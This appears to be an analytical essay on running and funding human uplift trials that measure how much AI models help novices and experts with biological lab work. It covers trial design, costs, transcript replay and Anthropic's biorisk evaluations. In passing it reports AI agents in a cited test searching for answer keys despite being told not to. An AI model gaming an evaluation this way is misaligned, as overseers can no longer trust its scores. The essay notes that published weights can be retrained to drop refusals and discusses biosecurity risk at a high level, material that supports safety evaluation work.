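Every model gets some users within a few weeks of its release. The first 20 people with Opus 5.5 would finish in early December, two months before a round starting on December 8 would end. But each model would have few users, so the estimates would be imprecise. For a task that about half of people complete, the margin of error on uplift would be about 15 percentage points for Fable 5, 22 for Opus 5 and 31 for Opus 5.5. The margin for Opus 5.5 would shrink with each intake until a successor appeared, but Opus 5 would get no users beyond its 40.

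This version also never tests Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in the same intake, so it can compare them only through their controls. Keeping the old model's arm open for one or two more intakes would allow a direct comparison, but it would leave fewer people in every other arm.

The protocol must specify what happens when a participant's model is replaced midway, because this would be common. Anyone who started an eight-week stint between June 9 and September 21 would have seen at least one newer Anthropic model released before they finished. In the Active Site trial, everyone in the AI arm got GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. That was reasonable for comparing AI with no AI, but in a trial meant to compare models, we would learn little about either model from someone who spent five weeks with one and three with the other.

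It is better for participants to keep the model they started with. If the developer withdraws it, they move to its successor, and the main analysis still counts them in their original arm, as it does people who drop out. The team should report how many people switched. If most of an arm did, the team should label the result as coming from a mixture of two models.

A trial that never ends also has no natural moment to look at the results, and looking every month raises the chance of a false alarm. Platform trials in medicine usually deal with this by fixing in advance when analysts may look and when arms may open or close. *Always-On Experimentation* (2026) describes methods that let analysts look continuously and add or remove arms at any time, provided that these decisions depend only on past data. For example, a team could drop an arm because its results so far were flat, but could not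 delay adding a new model until an intake it knew to be unusually able. This flexibility usually makes intervals wider, which is most harmful when each arm has only 20 to 80 people.

A continuous trial would have around 110 people in the laboratory year-round, compared with 153 for eight weeks in 2025. It would give staff steady work but leave no breaks for fixing a bad task. Six-monthly rounds are the better default. A continuous trial makes more sense after a round has found substantial uplift, because the next model might require a quick decision and waiting for the next round would be risky.

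### Releases that can be tightened and releases that can't

Righetti would let testing of a released model wait until the next round only if its developer can still tighten the safeguards. If a company runs the model on its own servers and a later trial finds more uplift than expected, the company can strengthen its filters or restrict who gets access. A few months at higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He adds that the argument fails if the stakes between trials are too high or the gap is too long.

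It also fails for models whose weights are published. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers without the developer's filters, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer can take down its own copy but cannot recall the others. If a trial's results revealed a danger 25 weeks after the release, nobody could remove it.

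Even the release of a hosted model is only partly reversible, because tightening the filters in December doesn't remove advice that somebody saved in August. The developer also needs to have filters in place before it can tighten them. Righetti points out that recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, and he wants companies to have tested safeguards ready before a trial shows a need for them. If a company starts building only when the result arrives, a delay of 25 weeks could become 40 or more.

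These are reasons to run the trial before release, at least for models with published weights. This is difficult in practice because developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned launch, while a wet-lab trial takes eight weeks after everyone has been recruited and trained.

But companies choose their own launch dates. A company planning to release an open-weight model could first offer it only through its own servers, run the trial on that version, and publish the weights if the result is reassuring. If a team was ready to start and the analysis took four weeks, this would delay publication by about 12 weeks. The delay has a real commercial cost, especially if a competitor publishes in the meantime. It looks more reasonable for a model that is clearly more capable than any already available to download than for one that only matches them.

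Trials of hosted models could also give early warning of what open-weight models may later be able to do. If open-weight models took a year to match today's best hosted models, a six-monthly series would normally have reported on that level by then, since its longest delay is 38 weeks if the results are analysed promptly. If they took only three months, the warning would usually come too late.

Short written trials fit into a launch schedule. Mercor's *STEM Uplift Trials ($40/h)*, a recruitment notice for a study with an unnamed AI laboratory, offers $40 an hour for 16 hours of remote work over two days. The study is recruiting science graduates from outside biology, with no wet-lab experience, to document their approach and submit detailed protocols. Paying 150 participants at that rate would cost $96,000. A trial like this can show before launch whether novices write better plans with the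 new model, but not whether they could carry them out.

### What the first large trial cost

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 for each of its 153 participants. Righetti compares this with the cost of two well-known sets of biology questions for AI models: an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He concludes that cost is less of a barrier to trials than people might assume.

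The LAB-Bench figure may be too high. It matches a two-year grant of $2,946,250 that Open Philanthropy recommended to the nonprofit FutureHouse for creating biology benchmarks. The grant was for a program of benchmarks, so LAB-Bench alone may have cost less.

The larger difference is what they cost to use again. A benchmark costs little to run on the next model. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* records an $18,550 grant for a website that tracks frontier models' results on biology tests. The Active Site trial spent about that much for every one and a half participants. Testing people costs more even when they only take a written test. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant to measure how a group of experts does on the Virology Capabilities Test.

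Righetti answers that models beat most benchmarks within months. A benchmark valued mainly for showing that models are still worse than experts must then be replaced, which brings its cost per useful year closer to that of a trial. This argument is fair for benchmarks used to rule out danger, but it applies less to those used to track progress, which stay useful until models all score about the same.

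### A yearly budget

The cost of a series depends on how much of the $12,400 is fixed and how much rises with each participant. Righetti gives only the total, but job advertisements give an idea of the cost per participant. Active Site's summer 2026 project paid $26.25 an hour for 160 hours plus a bonus of $230 to $2,400, or between $4,430 and $6,600 per person. *Molecular Biology Technician*, which the organization advertised under its former name, Panoplia Laboratories, offered similar terms for a six-week project. It paid $30 an hour for 150 hours plus $1,000 for completing the tasks, or $5,500 in total.

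The following illustrative budget assumes $7,500 per participant, with $5,500 for pay and $2,000 for supplies, laboratory tests and AI use. It adds $600,000 a year for a small permanent team and its laboratory, and $150,000 per round for recruitment, ethics review and setup. With 75 people per arm, one round with two arms costs $1.88 million, close to the cost of the 2025 trial.

| Program for one year | Participants | Fixed and setup costs | Cost of participants | Total |
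|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round: control and new model | 150 | $0.75M | $1.13M | $1.88M |
| Two rounds: control and new model | 300 | $0.90M | $2.25M | $3.15M |
| Two rounds: control, old model and new model | 450 | $0.90M | $3.38M | $4.28M |
| Two rounds: control, old model and two new models | 600 | $0.90M | $4.50M | $5.40M |
| Continuous trial: 60 people a month | 720 | $0.90M | $5.40M | $6.30M |

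Each extra arm costs about $560,000 per round. Testing several models together still saves money, because they share a control arm. A trial of one new model with its own control needs 150 people, while a trial of three new models with a shared control needs 300, or 100 per model.

Trials with experts would cost more. FutureHouse aims to pay biology specialists the equivalent of $50 to $100 an hour for evaluation work, so 160 hours of an expert's time would cost $8,000 to $16,000, compared with $4,200 for a novice before any bonus. Expert grading would cost comparatively little. If two experts each spent an hour on each of 450 written plans, at $75 an hour, grading would cost $67,500.

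*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes cutting the cost of a new trial by reusing data from patients in an earlier one when the old and new models make the same prediction about them. This suits a model that gives a doctor one risk score, but it would rarely help in an eight-week uplift trial, because two chatbots will hardly ever give a novice the same advice throughout.

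### Is adding a model cheap?

Righetti writes that most costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. The second claim is true of the trial he helped run, where everyone in the AI arm could use every model, so adding one meant another account and some usage fees. But that trial couldn't show which model had helped, and neither could a later one that added models the same way.

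To measure a model separately, researchers need a separate group of participants and space for them to work. In the 2025 trial, the two arms worked in different rooms, in a morning and an afternoon session, and the team chose its randomization method to make sure both had enough workstations. A third arm would have needed another room or session. Recruitment was already short of its target, with 153 people enrolled instead of 160.

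At a total of $12,400 per person, most of the cost is fixed only if each additional participant adds less than $6,200. Pay alone would be $4,430 to $6,600 at the 2026 rates. Righetti may therefore be right that most costs were fixed in 2025, if bonuses and supplies were modest, but even at the lowest of these figures another 75 people would add $332,000 in pay. The fixed share also falls as a series adds arms and rounds. In the illustrative budget, it is 40% for a single round with two arms and 21% for two rounds with three arms.

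### Is staff the limit, or money?

Righetti thinks the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them, especially people who are very good at operations. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval, recruit participants and keep the laboratory running, and someone then had to search hundreds of pages of conversations for wrong advice. Righetti had a reason to stress the shortage, since Active Site was hiring when he wrote this and he says he hopes it will find good candidates, but the staffing figures support him. If each round took a team of four a year, running one every six months would require two such teams working in alternation.

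Righetti thinks later trials can be faster because the team will already know how to run them. If preparation, sessions and analysis together took six months, one team could do two rounds a year, with no spare time for illness, resignations or a failed task.

Money also becomes a limit once the trials are big enough to compare successive models. Detecting a rise in success from 20% to 30% takes 293 people per arm, as calculated earlier. Two rounds a year with three arms of that size would cost about $14.1 million in the illustrative budget. Scoring the share of segments completed would save more than any other choice in the protocol, cutting the requirement to about 110 people per arm and the cost to $5.9 million.

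Staffing also depends on whether funding is continuous. Someone with the skills to run a laboratory for 150 beginners will not wait months between grants, and if the team breaks up after each round, the next team has to learn everything again. Active Site asks for "sustained commitment and resources". A promise of $4 million a year for three years would therefore buy more than three separate $4 million grants, each approved after the previous round had ended.

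### Who could pay

The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI developers, funded the first trial together with two philanthropic organizations, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation.

**AI companies** have the most obvious reason to pay, since the trials test their products. If six of them split the $4.28 million program equally, each would pay about $710,000 a year, less than half the cost of running a two-arm trial alone. Sharing the cost also removes the temptation to let a competitor pay for control data that everyone can use. But company funding could make the trials less independent. In the 2025 trial, the funders had no authority over the design or conduct, but the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorized publication. It would be safer to leave funders off any body that decides what to publish, since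 a series of trials may one day produce bad news about a funder's model.

**Philanthropic funders** can act quickly and have no product to protect, but they usually give money for fixed periods. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) asks them to dedicate funding to uplift research, including studies that follow users across generations of models, and to require preregistration in return. It also suggests small, fast grants for urgent studies when a new model shows an unexpected jump in capability. Such a grant could pay for a two-day written trial within weeks, but not for a wet-lab round unless a team and a laboratory were already waiting.

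Governments can commit money for longer, and Righetti suggests that public AI safety institutes could run the trials themselves. In October 2026, the UK announced an additional £120 million for its AI Security Institute, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. At $1.34 to the pound, the $4.28 million program would cost £3.2 million a year, under 3% of that sum. However, the money also has to cover the Institute's work on many other risks.

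The same announcement included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The government's description, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, says the lab will initially work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Uplift trials are not among these first tasks, though the lab seems well suited to them. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it up to £200 million, mostly as credits for using their models. Credits would help pay for tests of models alone, but the largest expense in a wet-lab trial is likely to be wages.

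## Putting old participants' questions to new models

A finished trial leaves a record of what beginners asked an AI model when they were stuck. In transcript replay, researchers put those questions to a newer model, grade its answers, and compare them with the answers participants got at the time. Researchers don't need to recruit people or open a laboratory, so they can repeat the test within days of a model's release. Because the questions stay the same, an improvement can't come from users who have learned to ask better ones. But replay measures only the quality of the advice, while uplift also depends on what people do with it.

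Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University used the same idea to check published claims about AI, retesting 50 widely cited findings on 20 models (Turner, 2026, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*). Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings no longer held or had become much weaker.

For an uplift trial, a replay could work like this:

1. The team picks a decision that matters to the task and has an answer that experts can check.
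2. It finds the questions that participants asked about that decision and draws a random sample, with only a few from each person.
3. It puts each question to every new model several times, because answers vary, and includes the files that the participant had attached.
4. It mixes the new answers with the recorded old ones and removes anything that identifies the model.
5. Experts grade the answers, and the team compares the share of correct advice by model generation.

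The transcripts contain the old model's answers, so researchers can compare them with a new model's answers even if the developer has withdrawn the old model. Graders have to mark the old answers again, because their standards may have changed.

The team has to sample because there are too many prompts to grade them all. AI users in the Active Site trial averaged 23 prompts a day, according to Hong and colleagues, so 77 people attending all 39 sessions would have written almost 70,000. Suppose the team samples 300 questions and compares the original answers with one answer from each of three newer models. If two experts each spend five minutes on every one of the 1,200 answers, grading takes 200 hours and costs $15,000 at $75 an hour, less than 1% of what the trial cost. If the sample has five questions from each of 60 people, and results for questions from the same person have a pairwise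 correlation of 0.3, the 300 questions give about as much information as 136 from different people.

AI graders could mark many more answers, but they need checking. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried one on laboratory instructions written by AI and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study. They also found it hard to write marking rules that dealt properly with clarity and the order of steps.

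Replaying only the questions that the old model got wrong exaggerates progress. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. Its recorded score on the questions it got wrong is 0%, but it would get about 60% of them right on a second try. A newer model that was no better would therefore seem to have improved by about 60 percentage points.

### Why the cloning task failed in 2025

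Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research organization RAND, studied the transcripts and notebooks of the Active Site trial to find out why AI had helped so little. They began with the molecular cloning task, a harmless exercise that only 12 of the 77 people in the AI arm completed. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials from a list and a suitable method for using them.

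The researchers picked this step because every later step depended on it, a model with enough context should have been able to help with it, and the notebooks showed what people had done. Because a model should have been able to help, the step is a favorable test for newer models. Progress may be slower on steps that depend on handling cells or judging a blurry photograph.

The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Only 12 then succeeded, so the main obstacle seemed to be a lack of practical skill. But many of the 56 had requested several possible materials, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

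| AI arm | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | Not separated | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those who seemed able to succeed | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

The original coding implied that 44 of the 48 people who requested materials and failed had failed at the laboratory work. After the recoding, 31 had plans that couldn't have worked, and the other 17 had failed with plans that could have worked.

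The 41% probably overestimates practical skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate "could be as high as" that. One reason is that they classified people by their last attempt. Someone who began with the right materials, made a mistake in the laboratory and then switched to the wrong ones would count as having chosen badly. Leaving such people out of the 29 omits practical failures and inflates the success rate.

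A wrong choice in a notebook also doesn't always come from the model's advice, because the participant may have ignored good advice or never asked. But trial co-author Joe Torres says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made. The older models also answered poorly written questions much worse. This matters a great deal for novices, who often don't know which details to include.

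A test with only well-written questions can miss such an improvement. Suppose an old model answers 80% of well-written questions correctly and 30% of poorly written ones, while a new model gets 90% and 80%. The test would show a gain of 10 points. But if three quarters of novices' questions are poorly written, the share of their questions answered correctly would rise from 42.5% to 82.5%, a gain of 40 points.

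Some readers took the original trial as evidence that novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain only through practice. Others thought the models of the time weren't good enough. The reanalysis supports the explanation about model quality for the choice of materials, but 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so practical skill mattered too.

The answer affects where biosecurity money should go. *November 2026 links* (Turner, 2026) quotes the researchers as writing that if tacit knowledge is an insurmountable barrier, the field should focus more on insiders and on AI agents misusing contract laboratories or cloud labs (remotely operated laboratories).

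SecureBio had already taken a position before the reanalysis came out. Nine days earlier, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argued that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on people's lack of laboratory experience. Mak also co-wrote the reanalysis. The earlier position and the shared authorship are good reasons for another team to repeat the recoding from the same notebooks, preferably without knowing who succeeded.

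### How much difference better advice could have made

A rough calculation gives an idea of what the 2025 participants might have done with correct advice. Suppose that all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed it, and that they had then succeeded at the same rate as the 29 with a workable plan. The expected number of successes is

60 × 12/29 ≈ 25

or 32% of the arm, compared with the actual 12 (16%). The 12 in 29 is itself uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%, which corresponds to between 15 and 36 successes.

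In the control arm, 18% completed the cloning task. Uplift would therefore have been about 14 percentage points instead of the −3 that Active Site observed. With groups this small, the margin of error is also about 14 points either way, so even that result would have been of borderline statistical significance.

The weakest assumption is that people who chose wrongly would have done as well in the laboratory as those who chose correctly. Those who chose correctly may be more able in general, for example because they read more carefully or are more persistent, and this would also help them with the practical work. Changing this assumption changes the estimate considerably.

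| If all 60 had followed correct advice | Expected successes out of 77 |
|---|---|
| The 31 with unworkable plans would all have failed in the laboratory anyway | 12 (16%) |
| They would have succeeded half as often as the 29 | 18 (24%) |
| They would have succeeded as often as the 29 | 25 (32%) |

People also don't always follow good advice. If only 70% of the 31 had followed it, the 25 would have fallen to 21. But correct advice in the first week would have left more time to practice, which could have raised the success rate above 41%. A better model might also have helped the 17 people who never requested any materials. If they had started and succeeded at the same rate, the total would have been 32, so 25 isn't a strict upper limit.

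None of this applies directly to the trial's primary outcome, which required success at three tasks. Only 18% of the AI arm succeeded at virus production, so better cloning advice couldn't have raised the primary outcome above 18% unless it also helped more people succeed at that task, for instance by leaving them more time for it.

### Where replay breaks down

A participant's second question depends on the first answer. Suppose an old model recommends the wrong materials, and the participant later asks why the experiment failed. A good new model would have recommended the right materials, so the participant would not have needed to ask. If researchers include the earlier conversation, they test whether the new model can recover from the old model's mistake. If they leave it out, the question may make no sense. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by using only the first question each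 participant asks about a decision.

Replaying single questions also penalizes a model for asking a question in return. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a set of cloning questions for AI models, acknowledges this limitation. Scientists often talk with a model over several turns, so it can ask what materials they have or revise a plan after feedback. In a replay, graders can count a useful request for more information separately from right and wrong answers, but they can't tell whether the novice would have known how to reply.

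A gain in accuracy on single questions can produce a proportionally larger gain in the chance of getting a whole plan right. If a plan needs three correct decisions and each is independent, a model that is right 60% of the time gets all three right in 22% of cases, while one that is right 90% of the time does so in 73%. Accuracy rises by half, but the share of workable plans more than triples. In practice the decisions aren't independent, because a model that understands the goal is likely to get all three right.

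People may behave differently with a better model. When Hong and colleagues surveyed participants during the trial, AI users came to think between the second and eighth weeks that AI had helped them less, while controls became more convinced that it would have helped them. People who trust a model more might ask it about steps that the 2025 participants looked up on YouTube, and old transcripts contain few questions about those steps. Both arms rated YouTube as their most helpful source.

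People may make poor decisions even when a model gives them good advice. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which nearly 1,300 people judged what was wrong in a medical scenario and what to do about it. Those using AI models made no better decisions than those using other sources. They often didn't know what information the model needed, and its answers frequently mixed good and bad recommendations. A patient might miss good advice in such an answer that a medically trained grader could pick out. Graders in a replay should therefore mark what a novice would probably do after reading the answer, as well as whether it contains the correct advice.

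Images also matter, since most AI users in the Active Site trial uploaded some. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that daily laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, and that tests built from published figures may miss these. If the original photographs are missing, researchers can replay only the questions that make sense without them, and these may be the easier ones.

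New models may also find the answers online. *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* (Jung, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to draw conclusions from medical research on the web. The agents searched for the published conclusions used as the answer key, even though they had been told not to. The same could now happen with Active Site's cloning task, because the SecureBio and RAND article gives the correct choice of materials. Researchers could turn off web search in later replays, but they would then be testing a weaker product than people use. It would be better to write new versions of the exercise with different materials and check that they are equally hard for the old models.

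### Replaying a decision or simulating a novice

Researchers can give a new model more context than a single question, or let it talk to another AI that plays the novice.

| Method | What the new model gets | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single question | One recorded question and its files | Cheap and easy to grade | Leaves out the rest of the conversation |
| Decision point | Everything the participant had up to an important choice | Tests the choice in context | Needs complete records, which may contain the old model's mistakes |
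| Simulated novice | A live conversation with an AI playing a participant | Each question responds to the new model's answers | The AI may know more and write better than a real novice |

The second method already exists for professional research. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) uses 20 tasks built from real laboratory records. In each task, an AI agent receives what the laboratory knew at a certain point and chooses the next step, which the researchers compare with the laboratory's decision. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. Agents generally interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An expert might supply such a hint without thinking about it, but a novice probably couldn't.

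Two parts of this method need changing for an uplift trial. Reilly and colleagues used the laboratory's decision as the answer key, but novices often decide badly, so experts have to write the key. LabBench reworked tasks that were too easy, which makes sense for a benchmark but would distort the result of a replay, because the questions should be as hard as the ones participants faced.

Decision points can also come from the control arm. A control participant's notebook shows what they knew when they chose their materials, and an old model's mistakes haven't influenced it. If a new model can choose the right materials based on those notes, this suggests it could have helped someone who had started without AI.

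A simulated novice solves the problem of follow-up questions only if it behaves like a real one. An AI that has read thousands of biology papers may mention the crucial detail without being asked, and it doesn't get bored or misread its own notes as a person might. Telling it to "act like a beginner" may change its tone more than it limits the knowledge it uses.

Researchers can test the simulation against a finished trial by having simulated novices work with the 2025 models and comparing them with the people who used those models. Among the 60 people who requested materials, 29 ended with a workable plan. If 55 of 60 simulated novices do so, they are too capable, and researchers shouldn't trust the simulation's results with a 2026 model. The simulation should also match how many questions people asked, how often they left out important details and how often they ignored the answer.

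Researchers should build the simulation from some participants' records and test it on the others, because they could adjust it until it matched any one group. If a later trial uses newer models, they should also use it to predict the trial's result before anyone sees it. The AI that plays the novice has to stay the same from one replay to the next, or a change in the novice could look like a change in the model being tested. Even a faithful simulation would cover only the planning, since it can't do the lab work.

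### What to record, and what to ask participants

Most of these problems are easier to prevent during the trial than to repair afterwards.

| Record | Why a later replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Every conversation in order, with times, files and images at their original quality | Shows what the model knew when it answered |
| The exact model version, settings, hidden instructions and tools | Makes the old and new conditions comparable |
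| The task text and the list of materials as participants saw them | Supplies context that people often forgot to mention |
| Searches and copies of the pages people opened | Shows what else influenced them, and provides decision points from controls |
| Dated notes on every attempt, including what the person used | Separates bad plans from practical mistakes |
| A short reason for each important choice | Shows whether the person was following the model's advice |

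Active Site recorded chats and searches throughout the trial, and its notebooks made the recoding possible. Researchers can't later reconstruct why a participant made a choice, but the participant could record the reason in a few seconds by selecting "the AI recommended it", "I found it online" or "I guessed". With 60 such answers, a team could estimate how often people follow correct advice instead of assuming a figure such as 70%. The question might make people think harder about their choices, so both arms should answer it.

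Participants need to agree to replay before the trial starts. The consent form should say that researchers may send questions, photographs and notebook pages to companies and models that don't exist yet, and that outside teams may analyze them. It should ask separately for permission to use participants' conversations to build a simulated novice. People should be able to refuse either use and still take part. The team should report how many refused and whether they did worse in the trial than those who agreed, because a replay without the weakest participants would make the old advice look more useful than it was.

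Staff should remove names and other personal details from the transcripts but keep spelling mistakes and vague wording, which are part of what the replay tests. They should have each AI company agree not to store the questions or train on them. The team could also set aside a random fifth of the questions and use them only when a later model's score on the others looks suspiciously high.

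## What developers and governments rerun on new models

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI developers as of July 2025 and lists a biological uplift trial only for Anthropic. It lists "None" for the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The largest developers do test new models for biological risk before release, but most of the tests they repeat evaluate the model alone, without human participants.

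### From automated tests to a decision

Anthropic describes its process in unusual detail in its system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that it publishes at release. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Staff run automated question sets and computer tasks on several snapshots, which are versions of the model saved during training. Some are "helpful-only" versions that don't refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic reports the highest score that any snapshot achieved.
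2. Outside specialists question the model for a few days, looking for dangerous advice and for mistakes.
3. For some models, people attempt a planning task with or without the model.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer weigh all the results and decide which safeguards the model needs.

A model needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a biological weapon. It needs stricter ASL-4 safeguards if it could substantially help a moderately well-funded state program.

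Most of the automated tests can only rule out danger, so they stop being useful once a model does well on them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts' average of 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Anthropic called that test saturated in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. For Opus 4.5, the main quantitative evidence against the model needing ASL-4 safeguards came from three computational biology tasks, on which it still fell short, and from a trial with human participants.

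The human trial takes longest, so Anthropic runs it on an earlier snapshot. It then uses the automated scores to argue that this snapshot was as capable as the released model. For Claude Sonnet 4, however, Anthropic says the snapshot in its 2025 trial was likely less capable than the final model, so the measured uplift may be too low.

Company frameworks tie retesting mainly to changes in the model. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied to Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 called for a full assessment once a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or six months' worth of later improvements. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every new frontier model and smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Both let the company choose the tests, so a developer can comply without recruiting human participants.

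Anthropic's policy also measures danger against the tools available in 2023, when the policy was first published. But control participants in the company's trials use the internet as it is at the time of the trial. If the internet has become more helpful since 2023, the trials understate uplift as the policy defines it, and the understatement will grow with each round.

### Anthropic's trial with novices

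Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, has compared people who had both Claude and the internet with people who had only the internet. Since 2025 the company has published results from at least two planning tasks.

| System card | Participants | Task and time limit | Arms | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | Contractors, in groups of 8–10 | Plan for acquiring a biological weapon; 2 days | Internet only; Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | Deloitte, with a detailed rubric | Average scores of 25%, 63% and 42% |
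| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | PhD-level experts, number not given | Written protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus; 4 days | Internet only; Opus 4.5 | Rubric designed by Deloitte | Average score of 0.668 with the model, 1.97 times the control score |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Not given in the later comparison | Virology protocol | Opus 4.6 users, as a comparison for Mythos Preview | Critical failures | 6.6 on average |
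| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Reported as 33 PhD-level biologists, possibly for another task | Virology protocol | Controls; Mythos Preview | Average score and critical failures | 4.3 critical failures with the model |

Anthropic used the first trial to help decide whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards. It had decided that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 users scored 2.53 times as much as controls, which was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out ASL-3. It released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it called a "precautionary and provisional action" (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

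The caution was reasonable with so few people. Anthropic reports scores of 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. If 13 points is the standard deviation between people in groups of nine, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the scores runs from about 1.7 to 3.6, which includes the 2.8 threshold. If it is a standard error, the interval is much wider.

The upper threshold, an uplift of 5 times, was impossible to reach. Controls scored 25%, so even a perfect score in the AI arm would have been only 4 times as high. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it means the difference between the two groups, because that difference could be at most 0.75. A team can avoid setting an unreachable threshold by first running a small pilot with controls.

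Anthropic had given the same task to users of Sonnet 3.7 in an earlier round. Deloitte later updated the rubric. Under the updated rubric, Sonnet 3.7's uplift was 1.53 times, compared with 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The change in rubric therefore doesn't explain the rise, though the Sonnet 3.7 users were still tested in a different round.

The list of tests for Opus 4.5 does not include the acquisition trial. Anthropic was already applying ASL-3 safeguards by then, so another result with novices would probably not have changed the decision. But the novice series stops just after its largest increase, and the cards don't show whether novices would have done better with Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.

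### The expert trial and the figure of 1.97

The second trial concerned ASL-4. PhD-level experts wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus. Graders scored it and counted its critical failures, which are mistakes any one of which would probably make the protocol unworkable. Anthropic confirms the widely quoted figure of 1.97 in the Opus 4.5 card and gives results for two earlier models.

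| Model | Time limit | Score with model | Control score | Difference | Ratio | Critical failures with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | Not given | 0.403 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.498 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.668 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

(The control scores here are the scores with the model divided by the published ratios.)

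The ratio of model users' results to controls' results rose by only 8% from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, while the difference between them rose by almost half. This is partly because controls also did better, which Anthropic attributes to the longer time limit. The company therefore compared each model's users with the controls from the same trial. If it had compared Opus 4.5 users with the Opus 4 controls, the ratio would have been about 2.4.

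Using the right controls makes each result fair, but the two results still aren't comparable because the time limits differed. Two extra days might help AI users more than controls, because AI users could ask more questions and check the answers, or less, if they had already finished. Finding out would require giving some Opus 4 users four days as well.

Anthropic had preregistered two results that it would treat as an important sign of increasing capability: an average score more than twice the control score, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18. Twice the control score was about 0.678, and Opus 4.5 users averaged 0.668. If the groups were about as small and varied as in the novice trial, chance alone could easily move the average by 0.04, so a miss of 0.01 is no evidence that the true ratio is below 2.

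The count of critical failures supports Anthropic's decision better. The average was 5.8, well above the threshold of 4.5, and a single failure would probably ruin a protocol. Anthropic calls both thresholds highly conservative for this reason, and adds that a written protocol may correlate poorly with what someone could do in a laboratory. It also says it may change the thresholds as it learns more. That is sensible for a new test, but later results should then be reported against both the old and new thresholds.

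Uplift rose from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 on the task in which experts write a virology protocol, where both models have a result. The figures of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5 do not show a decline, because they come from different tasks. The 2.53 comes from contractors planning how to acquire a weapon, and the 1.97 comes from the expert task.

The figures for Mythos Preview are harder to interpret. *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's card, gives average scores in the virology trial ranging from 0.27 for controls to 0.68 for "agentic Mythos Preview". The label may mean that the model did most of the work itself. If so, dividing 0.68 by 0.27 wouldn't measure the uplift a person gets from using it.

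Another account of the card gives scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, for 33 participants. The control scores of 0.27 and 0.37 can't both describe the same group on the same task. The second account also mentions a task about a catastrophic scenario, so its figures may come from that task. Either way, they don't belong in the table above as the next result after Opus 4.5.

Critical failures are somewhat easier to follow across models. Mythos Preview users averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. If the maximum was still 18, 4.3 would have met the criterion that Anthropic preregistered for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 users made more critical failures than the 5.8 reported for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 may have been worse at this task, but small groups or a change in the trial could also explain the increase.

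### Releases that rely on an older result

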